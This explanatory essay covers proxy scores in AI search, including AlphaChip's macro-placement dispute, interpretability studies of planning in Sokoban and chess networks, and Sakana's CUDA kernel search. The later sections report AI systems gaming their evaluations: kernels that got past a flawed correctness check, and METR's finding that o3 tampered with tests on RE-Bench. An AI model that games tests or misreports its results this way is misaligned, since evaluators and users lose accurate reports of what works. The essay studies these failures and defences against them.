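A computer chip has millions of small logic gates, called standard cells, and often hundreds of much larger blocks, called *macros*, many of which hold memory. Macro placement is the task of choosing a position for each macro. These positions affect how much wire the chip needs, how much power it uses and how fast it can run. Engineers have worked on the problem for more than half a century.

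Google's score for macro placement, like the score in the budget example, leaves out something the designer wants. It doesn't measure timing, which is whether signals arrive soon enough, but engineers can measure that once the rest of the design is complete. Google trained a policy to lower this score. Other researchers then ran simulated annealing on the same score, completed the designs from both methods and compared them.

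### A quick score and a slow check

To measure a layout properly, commercial software has to place the standard cells and route every wire. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that this takes many hours, and sometimes over a day, for a single design. Their policy needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from, so they wanted a score that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds. The score in Google's later code has three parts:

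- **Wirelength.** For each set of points that a wire must connect, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. Points in grid cells (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5) need a rectangle 4 cells wide and 5 high, which counts as 9.
- **Density.** This measures how tightly the components fill the grid cells.
- **Congestion.** The program estimates how many wires will cross each grid cell and averages the most crowded ones.

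In the comparison below, the measured score is

wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

and lower is better. The 2020 version did not include density in the score. It made a limit on density a hard constraint instead.

The slow check produces the measures that engineers care about, including *routed wirelength* (the total length of wire in the routed design), power and timing. Each signal has to arrive before a deadline set by the chip's clock. *Slack* is the time to spare, so a late signal has negative slack. If three signals are late by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 nanoseconds, the *total negative slack* is −0.35 ns and the *worst negative slack* is −0.2 ns. For both measures, values nearer zero are better.

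Mirhoseini and colleagues included wirelength partly because it correlates with power and timing. But total wirelength counts an extra millimetre of wire the same whether its signal has time to spare or is already late.

### How the policy and the annealer work

Google's policy builds a layout like a plan, one macro at a time:

1. Sort the macros from largest to smallest.
2. Give the network a description of the circuit, the current partial layout and the next macro, along with a list of the grid cells where that macro may go. The network chooses one of these cells.
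3. Repeat step 2 until every macro has a position.
4. Group the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, and place them with a method that treats their connections as springs.
5. Compute the score, and adjust the network to make choices that lead to good scores more likely.

The network receives no feedback until the layout is complete, so it has to learn which early positions lead to good results. Google first trains it on other circuits (*pre-training*) and then trains it further on the circuit it has to place (*fine-tuning*).

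Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) built the competing annealer in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Their study first appeared in 2023, and a journal accepted the updated version in December 2025. The annealer starts from a complete layout and changes it by swapping, shifting, moving or shuffling macros, each equally often, or by flipping a macro, which it does 4% of the time. The temperature starts at 0.005, so at first the annealer accepts a layout that is worse by 0.005 about 37% of the time.

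Cheng and colleagues run eighty copies of the annealer, called workers, in parallel and coordinate them with *go-with-the-winners*, a method from 1994. At nine points during the run, the program ranks the workers' layouts by score, keeps the best eight and gives each of these to ten workers, which then continue separately. Every layout after the first selection therefore descends from one of eight. The method resembles local beam search, but with a long stretch of annealing between selections.

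The annealer examines an enormous number of layouts. On BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, each worker tries about 40 million moves.

### Nine test cases

Cheng and colleagues used three open-source circuits, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). They laid out each one with three manufacturing kits, which describe the components and wiring rules for one generation of chips. The kits were for 45-, 12- and 7-nanometre chips, where a smaller number means a newer generation.

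They trained Google's policy from scratch and also fine-tuned a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks from its AI chips (TPUs). They compared both with the annealer, layouts by human experts, an academic placement program called RePlAce, and a commercial one from Cadence. The annealer had the best score in six of the nine cases. The table shows the results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre kit, ordered by score.

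| Method | Score | Total negative slack (ns) | Routed wirelength (m) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealer | 0.878 | −3,012.8 | 28.9 | 4,512 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 0.970 | −1,486.5 | 33.2 | 4,569 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | −356.2 | 23.1 | 4,429 |
| Policy trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203.4 | 47.8 | 4,822 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | −868.0 | 26.9 | 4,485 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | −321.9 | 25.9 | 4,470 |

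The ranking by timing is almost the reverse of the ranking by score. In 13 of the 15 pairs of methods, the method with the better score has the worse total negative slack.

The human layout scored badly because of density and congestion. Its wirelength term was 0.054, the same as the annealer's, so the other two terms account for the whole gap between the annealer's score of 0.878 and the human layout's 1.263. They also make up about 94% of the annealer's score. Yet when Cheng and colleagues routed the human and fine-tuned-policy layouts of the two larger circuits, they found either no rule violations or similar numbers in both layouts. The score therefore seems to penalise some crowding that does little harm.

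Other cases do not fit this pattern so well:

| Circuit and kit | Annealer score | Fine-tuned policy score | Annealer slack (ns) | Fine-tuned policy slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 0.808 | 0.908 | −424.8 | −1,448.6 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 1.175 | 1.108 | −5.9 | −32.1 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | 1.139 | 1.063 | −941.0 | −629.0 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.928 | 0.950 | −141.1 | −105.0 |

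On BlackParrot in the 7-nanometre kit, the annealer did better on both measures. On MemPool Group in the 45-nanometre kit, the policy had the better score and the annealer had the better timing.

Cheng and colleagues write that the fine-tuned policy had better total negative slack than the annealer in six of the nine cases, but their table shows only five. Of these two methods, the one with the better score had the worse timing in six cases. If score and timing were unrelated, this would happen in at least six of nine independent cases about 25% of the time. The nine cases are weak evidence that a better score makes timing worse, and no evidence that it improves timing.

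The score predicted routed wirelength much better. Between the annealer and the fine-tuned policy, the method with the better score had the shorter routed wirelength in eight of nine cases. Its layout also used less power in seven cases and tied in one, though the difference in power was never more than about 2%.

Most of these comparisons rest on one run per method, and timing varies a lot from run to run. Cheng and colleagues repeated the annealing of Ariane in the 7-nanometre kit with ten random seeds. The result in the main comparison, −141.1 ns, was the worst of the ten. The average was −93.7 ns, and five of the ten runs beat the fine-tuned policy's −105.0 ns. One of the policy's five wins on timing may therefore be due to an unlucky seed for the annealer.

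The annealer also used far less computation than the policy. On BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre kit, it used about 900 processor-hours, while fine-tuning the policy used about 21,500, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, annealing would cost roughly $36 and fine-tuning roughly $2,100. The commercial placer used under three processor-hours and had less than an eighth of the annealer's total negative slack.

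### How well the score predicts the finished design

To test the score more directly, Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of Ariane in the 7-nanometre kit that the policy trained from scratch had produced, all with scores below 1.0. They completed each design and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the score and each final measure. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of layouts that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The last column gives the results of a similar test from their original 2023 study.

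| Final measure | Correlation with score, 7 nm | Pairs in the same order, 7 nm | Correlation with score, 45 nm (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 | 70% | 0.26 |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% | 0.05 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 | 53% | 0.20 |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 | 55% | 0.05 |

With 30 layouts, two unrelated measures would typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative. The 7-nanometre correlations for wirelength and power are well above this, but the timing correlations are not. ChiPBench, a benchmark of 20 circuits, also found only weak correlation between intermediate and final measures.

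In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defend the score, which they helped to develop. They point out that the 2023 correlations were weak but positive for every measure except area, which their method treats as a constraint. They also argue that machine learning often uses training targets loosely related to the final goal, as when a language model learns by predicting the next word. According to them, the developers of AutoDMP, another placement program, used similar measures and found that they correlated with the final results.

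They also object that the 2023 test included only layouts with scores below 0.9, which excluded most of the study's own results. A narrow range of scores usually lowers a correlation, so the score might still distinguish good layouts from terrible ones very well. But a search returns layouts from the low end of the range, and a score that cannot rank those layouts by timing cannot help the search choose among them on timing.

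The human layouts are stronger evidence of a score error than the correlations. In all nine cases, the human experts' layouts had worse scores but better total negative slack than the fine-tuned policy's. In seven cases they also had better timing than the annealer's, again with a worse score every time. Among the policy's own layouts, score was almost unrelated to timing. But the experts found layouts with better timing in a region where scores are poor, so following the score would not lead a program there.

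Cheng and colleagues' 2023 annealer ran 320 independent workers. Their new version, with 80 coordinated workers, improved the score on two of the three 45-nanometre circuits, by up to 26%. It reduced routed wirelength and power on all three, but improved total negative slack on only one. The older runs grouped the standard cells differently, so the search method may not explain every difference. Still, the results are consistent with the correlations, with consistent gains in wirelength and power but unpredictable effects on timing.

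### The dispute over Google's method

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that their policy could lay out a chip in under six hours. They reported that its layouts matched or beat human ones on all key measures, including power, performance and area, and that it outperformed simulated annealing and RePlAce.

A second group at Google reported in a 2022 manuscript that well-implemented annealing did better than the policy. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal Google committee found that the experiments did not support the manuscript's claims and declined to publish it. A 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues also challenged the 2021 paper, and that September *Nature* announced in a note added to the paper that it was investigating.

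*Nature* removed the note a year later and published an addendum by the original researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as telling them that little in the paper needed correcting. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, named the method AlphaChip and released the pre-trained network. Two months later, Markov (2024) renewed the criticism in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, arguing that the 2021 paper had withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results.

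Goldie and colleagues' response to the critics concentrated on the 2023 study, which they said had not run their method as published. The updated assessment answers their main objections:

| Objection to the 2023 study | Change in the updated assessment |
|---|---|
| It left out pre-training, the method's main advantage. | Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's pre-trained network on all the circuits. |
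| It used 26 programs to collect training examples instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. | They used 256 programs and kept the 8 GPUs, citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends this set-up. |
| It stopped training too early. | They doubled the training rounds from 200 to 400 and repeated runs that failed. |
| It used 45- and 12-nanometre kits, which are unlike modern ones. | They added an academic 7-nanometre kit and Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane. |
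| It rewrote parts of Google's code. | They calculated every final score with Google's program. |

The first change is the most important. Even with Google's own pre-trained network, the policy still scored worse than the annealer in six of nine cases. On Google's version of Ariane, the fine-tuned policy scored 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's published run, so Cheng and colleagues were probably training it correctly. The annealer scored 0.750, which is better than both.

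The two sides also disagree about how much pre-training helps. Goldie and colleagues report that on Ariane, a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in six. Cheng and colleagues found that both took about the same time on their three versions of Ariane. But on a circuit made of four copies of Google's Ariane, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while fine-tuning the pre-trained policy succeeded. The fine-tuned policy scored 0.707 after 189 hours, compared with 0.693 after ten hours for the annealer.

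The updated assessment does not settle the objection about modern chips. Google's files for Ariane lack the information for a full timing check, so the comparison on that circuit covers only the score and an estimate of wirelength. The academic 7-nanometre kit allows a full check, but it does not describe a commercial manufacturing process, and none of the circuits is a TPU block.

Google's evidence comes from circuits that outsiders cannot examine. In May 2020, its engineers compared layouts for 20 TPU blocks, ranking them by their final measures without knowing which method had produced them. The policy beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. The policy also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Goldie and colleagues say that licences for the commercial programs prohibit a public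 comparison. Communications of the ACM reported that it had asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and received none.

Google has also used the policy's layouts in production chips. Goldie and colleagues report 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Engineers would be unlikely to accept bad layouts for an expensive chip just to support a research paper, so this is good evidence that the layouts are usable. It does not show whether a well-tuned annealer would have produced better layouts with less computation.

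The policy might well beat human experts on TPU blocks and lose to them on open circuits, because the two comparisons involve different circuits, experts and software. Many of the participants also have a stake in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean developed AlphaChip, and Kahng helped to develop RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the 2022 Google manuscript and held a senior post at Synopsys, which licenses competing software.

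*Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (Infobae, October 2026) reports on Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded in late 2025 to design chips with AI. They say that AlphaChip once produced a doughnut-shaped arrangement that surprised engineers but worked better than a conventional one. If they are right, a strange layout with a good score is not necessarily an exploit, and engineers can find out whether it is one only by running the slow check.

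Other researchers have tried to build that check into training. *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement* (Gao, 2026) describes a policy that learns from the power and timing of completed designs, much as human experts revise a layout after seeing its results. On two public sets of circuits, the policy's total negative slack was on average 32.5% better than the next-best method's. But the quick score is still used as a target. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat recounts winning a 2026 placement contest whose objective was the lowest average proxy cost.

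### Did the policy exploit the score less?

In the BlackParrot table, the learned policy had a worse score than the annealer but half as much total negative slack. This may be because the policy optimised the score less, as beam search does in translation when it misses the optimum, so the table does not show that a learned policy is safer than an explicit search.

A fair test would compare the two methods at the same score. For example, researchers could stop the annealer when its score reached 0.970, the policy's result on BlackParrot, and then complete both designs. If the policy's layouts still had better timing over many runs, that would suggest the policy reaches a given score with less harm to the design. Cheng and colleagues did not run this test.

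In the test that repeated both methods, annealing did better. On Ariane in the 7-nanometre kit, nine runs of the policy trained from scratch had an average score of 0.949 and an average total negative slack of −160.0 ns. Ten annealing runs averaged 0.926 and −93.7 ns. The timing gap is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but it is evidence against the idea that policies exploit this score less than annealing does. The test did not include repeated runs of the fine-tuned policy.

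The policy in these experiments also needs the score for each new circuit, so the procedure is an explicit search in which a network proposes the candidates, rather than a pure learned policy. Cheng and colleagues trained the network on the target circuit for up to 400 rounds and kept the best-scoring layout from any round, much as best-of-n does. At the default of 256 layouts per round, that is up to about 100,000 scored attempts.

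Training did not reward the policy for timing either, because its only reward was the same score that guided the annealer. Placing large macros first, one at a time, might happen to produce layouts with better timing than making millions of small changes does, but the experiments did not isolate that effect. They also measured only the finished layouts, so they cannot show whether the network performs some kind of search internally.

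## Sokoban and chess: planning inside trained networks

Google's placement policy needed an explicit search for each circuit, but other trained networks choose moves without one. Such a network may have learned habits good enough to make search unnecessary, or it may have learned to do something like a search internally. Either could produce the same moves, so researchers have examined the computation inside networks that play Sokoban and chess.

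In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Similar dead ends trapped the planner FF. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and at most 8 × 8 open squares.

### A network with no planning module

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC by *model-free* reinforcement learning, without giving it the game's rules or a program for simulating moves. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step.

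DRC has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the main version, three layers update this memory, and the network runs through all three of them three times before each move. It keeps the memory between moves, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with a built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. But an ordinary deep network solved 96%, so a high success rate is poor evidence of planning. Better evidence came from making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, and since the board hadn't changed, the gain had to come from the extra computation.

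### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers look for a plan in a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it runs. They record activations on many levels and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from them something that happens later, such as which way a box will leave a certain square. If the probe works on new levels, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Because the probe might be computing the moves itself, researchers train a second probe on the board alone as a control.

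A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they edit the activations without changing the board and check whether the moves change as predicted. This can show that a stored plan drives behaviour, but not how the network arrived at the plan or whether it compared the plan with others.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on DRC in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Each probe read 32 numbers at one square and predicted whether the player would step onto that square, or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than the board-only controls, and their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

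Then they built levels with a short route, which DRC normally took, and a long one. The edits marked the short route's squares as never used and pointed the player, or a box, towards the long route. An edit succeeded if DRC then solved the level by the long route. The table compares edits based on the probes with random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
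|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits may do so well because these levels have only two routes, and anything that disrupts the short one can send the player along the other. The levels were also simple and handmade, with 25 of each type plus rotations and reflections.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on standard hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change a box's direction worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three other directions worked. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck.

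Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the player's route shows why prediction and causation need separate tests. It predicted the route fairly well, but edits based on it changed the player's direction as intended only 7% of the time. Bush and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time with a similar probe. They edited many squares at once in easy levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and left contradictory information elsewhere.

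### Walking in circles to gain time

DRC sometimes moves the player in a loop that touches no box and ends where it began. This version of the game deducts 0.1 points for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training rewarded the loops because they give the network time to extend its plan before it makes an irreversible push.

Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level. When a loop begins, the stored plan is worse than usual, and during the loop it improves about 60% faster per step than outside loops. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with the same number of steps standing still, the player then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

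They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The network stood still more often and walked in fewer loops, but the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. Although the success rate fell from roughly 70% to 60%, it is hard to explain why standing still would replace the loops if the loops were accidents.

Training might favour loops because a fatal push loses much more reward than a short loop. Suppose a level takes 30 steps to solve and the time limit is 120. One fatal push then forfeits the 10-point bonus and at least one point for a box, and adds 90 steps at a penalty of 0.1 points each, a loss of about 20 points. A six-step loop loses 0.6 points, so it breaks even if it raises the chance of success by three percentage points. Six steps of standing still raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. On easy levels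 the gain would be smaller, and a network that looped everywhere would lose reward.

### How a route forms

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to individual weights, the numbers that training adjusts. DRC's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The team identified 59 of these as *path channels*. A path channel for "right", for instance, is active on the squares from which a box or the player will later move right.

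When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. The weights between channels build a route as follows:

1. Channels become active next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Activity spreads from square to square, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. It spreads more strongly in a straight line than round a corner.
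3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This stops the route and can travel back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can form.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network normally settled on one within a couple of moves. After they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. A separate group of channels stores later moves without this competition, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

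The account also made it possible to improve the network without retraining it. DRC had trained on 10 × 10 boards, including walls, and multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other trained copies of the network. The account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear function.

### Looking ahead in chess

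Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability, can also play alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), this network reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without search. Earlier in 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained another network that plays without explicit search, arguably close to grandmaster level. The strength of both networks still depends on a great deal of conventional search done beforehand, because Leela learned from games played with tree search and the other network learned from the evaluations of the engine Stockfish.

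Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves inside Leela's network, which keeps separate activations for each square of the board. They took 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, and altered each position slightly so that the best move was no longer as good. Then they ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations on one square with those from the altered position.

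The destination square of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most other squares. Replacing its activations in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square would reduce it only to 37% on average. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

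This is good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, and their puzzles are unusually sharp positions, often involving a sacrifice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves. These traces weakened with distance and varied greatly between types of puzzle.

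Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so both lines evidently affect the choice. This doesn't show that the network compares their outcomes, because the moves' probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering one raises the others. Cruz concludes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

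### Correct moves that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would output at each layer by switching off the updates from later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. In another 23,601 puzzles of similar difficulty, the final output was correct.

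The network had the right move just before the last stage of its last layer in 63% of these "forgotten" puzzles, and the tests of look-ahead gave much the same results on them as on solved puzzles. Both findings suggest that the right move wasn't just a lucky hit by one of the 15 layers. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move.

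Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for cautious play. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same shift, it also solved 34% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. Part of the shift's effect may therefore be to make the network favor attacking moves in general, which puzzles tend to reward. The late layers also improve play overall. In a tournament between layers, the final output was rated 2,268 and the layer before it 1,670.

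### Comparison with explicit search

| | Explicit search | DRC in Sokoban | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | The program can list them | Partial routes, sometimes two at once | At least two lines in some puzzles |
| Ranked by a score | Yes | Stronger activity wins, but it is not a measure of reward | Each move gets a probability, with no known comparison of outcomes |
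| Extra computation | More or longer plans | Longer, more accurate plans, up to a limit | Not possible without outside search |
| Persistent errors | Score errors, and search errors if time runs out | Early pushes and very long routes | Winning moves that late layers override |

Whether DRC searches depends partly on the second row. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the highest-valued one. They did not find a value stored for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search. The 2025 study of path channels likens the strength of a route's activity to a value, and calls DRC a mesa-optimiser, an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

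That comparison is loose, because the activity does not decrease with the length of a route, although every step reduces the reward. DRC tends to choose whichever route connects first. If a route grew by one square at each end per round, a 6-square route would connect after three rounds and a 10-square route after five, so DRC would usually choose the shorter one. Breadth-first search also finds a shortest route without comparing lengths, because it takes the first route to reach the goal, so DRC could be searching even without scoring length. But breadth-first search extends all routes evenly, while DRC favours straight lines and certain directions, and the researchers were able to make it take the longer of two routes. It seems fair to describe DRC as searching with a biased, implicit ranking, while for Leela's network the evidence supports only look-ahead.

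Extra computation helps DRC less reliably than it helps an explicit search. Taufeeque and colleagues found that success declined slightly when DRC stood still for more than 16 steps. On simple zigzag levels, an adapted version of DRC failed at every size from 16 × 16 upwards, however long it stood still. Guez and colleagues compared a larger DRC with a tree search guided by a small one. The larger network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, and the tree search solved 94% in ten hours. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the network, because these were levels that a similar network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

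In chess, the full Leela engine finds the overridden correct moves if it does enough tree search. The policy slows this search, because the engine spends less time on moves to which the policy gives a low probability. Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the chosen one. If that estimate is the measured score, these failures are search errors, since the better move also scores higher.

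### Getting stuck in a puzzle or in training

A network can meet a local optimum while it solves a level. Suppose the player has pushed three boxes onto targets, and one of them blocks the way for the fourth. Pushing that box off its target loses a point, and no other single move gains one, so a hill climber guided only by immediate reward would stop. A planner that looks further ahead would take the loss to earn the bonus for finishing the level. DRC solved some levels only when it had extra time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels. Standing still for six steps let it form a better plan before that push.

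Training also has local optima. Here a configuration is a complete set of weights, a neighbour is a set with slightly different weights, and the score is the average reward over the training levels. Training can get stuck at weights that produce a mediocre strategy, such as pushing the nearest boxes onto targets and ignoring the rest, if every small change to the weights lowers the average reward. Extra time on a level doesn't change the weights, so it won't help if the network uses that time to carry out the same strategy.

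Guez and colleagues saw signs of a local optimum when they trained DRC on only 1,000 levels. The network solved a smaller share of its training levels than networks trained on far larger sets did, although one might expect it to memorise so few. They suspect that a large set contains enough easy levels to lead the network towards harder ones, and warn that local optima among strategies can be a problem. They did not map how the score changes with the weights, so the network may instead have been on a plateau. If it never finishes a hard level, it never receives the bonus for doing so, and small changes to the weights don't affect that part of the score.

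Leela's forgotten puzzles look like a training failure too, but probably of a different kind. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these positions, and it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. The targets would therefore have favoured the correct move if such positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. Cautious play may be the best policy for the games Leela did train on. If so, a better optimiser would have learned the same habit, and the remedy would be to add sharp tactical positions to the training games.

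## Fast programs and coding agents: does a trained system seek the score?

A network that plays Sokoban earns most of its reward by finishing levels, so we can't tell from its moves whether training taught it to seek solutions or to seek reward. The two goals can differ in programming, where a flawed test can give full marks to a program that does not work. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced an explicit search for fast programs, and some of the programs it returned were fast only because they bypassed the check on their answers. Four months later METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported that trained agents were tampering with the tests in its programming tasks, although they received no reward for their scores there.

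### An evolutionary search for fast GPU programs

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make neural networks cheaper to run, but few engineers have the skills to write them. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, had language models write them in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Their procedure works like this:

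1. A language model translates an operation from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into a CUDA kernel.
2. An evaluation program runs the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, the language model gets a summary of the error and tries again.
3. A group of language models proposes four new versions. Their prompt contains up to five correct kernels from earlier rounds, in order from slowest to fastest.
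4. The evaluation program checks and times the new versions and adds them to the collection. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the fastest kernel that passed the check wins.

The measured score is the speed-up, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. The intended value is the time the kernel would save in real use, which is zero if its answers are wrong.

The next candidates in this search are whatever the language models tend to write after reading the earlier ones, so the search has no fixed neighbourhood, but it can still get stuck. In one test on multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal, the ordinary search reached 0.49 times PyTorch's speed. It reached about 4.4 times when the models were also prompted every second round to combine features of different kernels. Doing this every fourth round gave only 0.65 times, so luck may explain part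 of the difference.

Sakana tried the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, and reported a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186 and 1.34 times over all 250. On the project page, Lange and colleagues led with much larger claimed speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which had reached 4.4 times in the test above.

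### How the speed-ups shrank

Outsiders could not reproduce the results. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user spotted the problem after examining some of the kernels. Sakana had conceded the problem by 24 February, four days after the date on the report. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news article, quotes the company's statement that a flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

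An evolutionary search spreads such an exploit once it finds one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so later rounds mostly produce variations on it. In Sakana's procedure, a kernel with a false speed-up would have gone into the next prompt as the fastest example. Best-of-n has no such feedback because its draws are independent.

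Sakana published a revised study that September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the search achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average was 1.49 times after the team excluded every task with a known loophole. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

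A few exploits can produce a gap that large. One false 120-fold speed-up adds about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks, so three would account for the whole difference. They would hardly change a median, so the original medians were more believable than the headline figures. Smaller errors can still affect medians. *KernelFoundry* (2026) retimed some of the original kernels, and many that Sakana had listed as faster than PyTorch were slower. Differences in hardware or software may explain some of these reversals.

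The revised benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and times it in more than one way. Language models also screen the candidates for errors before the hardware test, with an accuracy of 73% to 82% on small test sets. Under these stricter tests, the search still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, so it could produce useful results once the scoring improved.

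Nobody has found a way to close every loophole in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies mathematicians who worked with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also uses language models to evolve programs, and lists exploits as a frequent failure. An AI critic reviewed each scoring program for common loopholes before the search began, but new exploits still appeared regularly. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering* instead has a second agent inspect every program that passes, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of new programs. This keeps an exploit from spreading as long as the second agent recognises it.

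### Agents that tamper with their tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) uses "reward hacking" for any way of raising a score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. An early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one task it happened in every run. The agent could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which may have prompted the hacking. METR notes that RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that the two sets used different supporting software.

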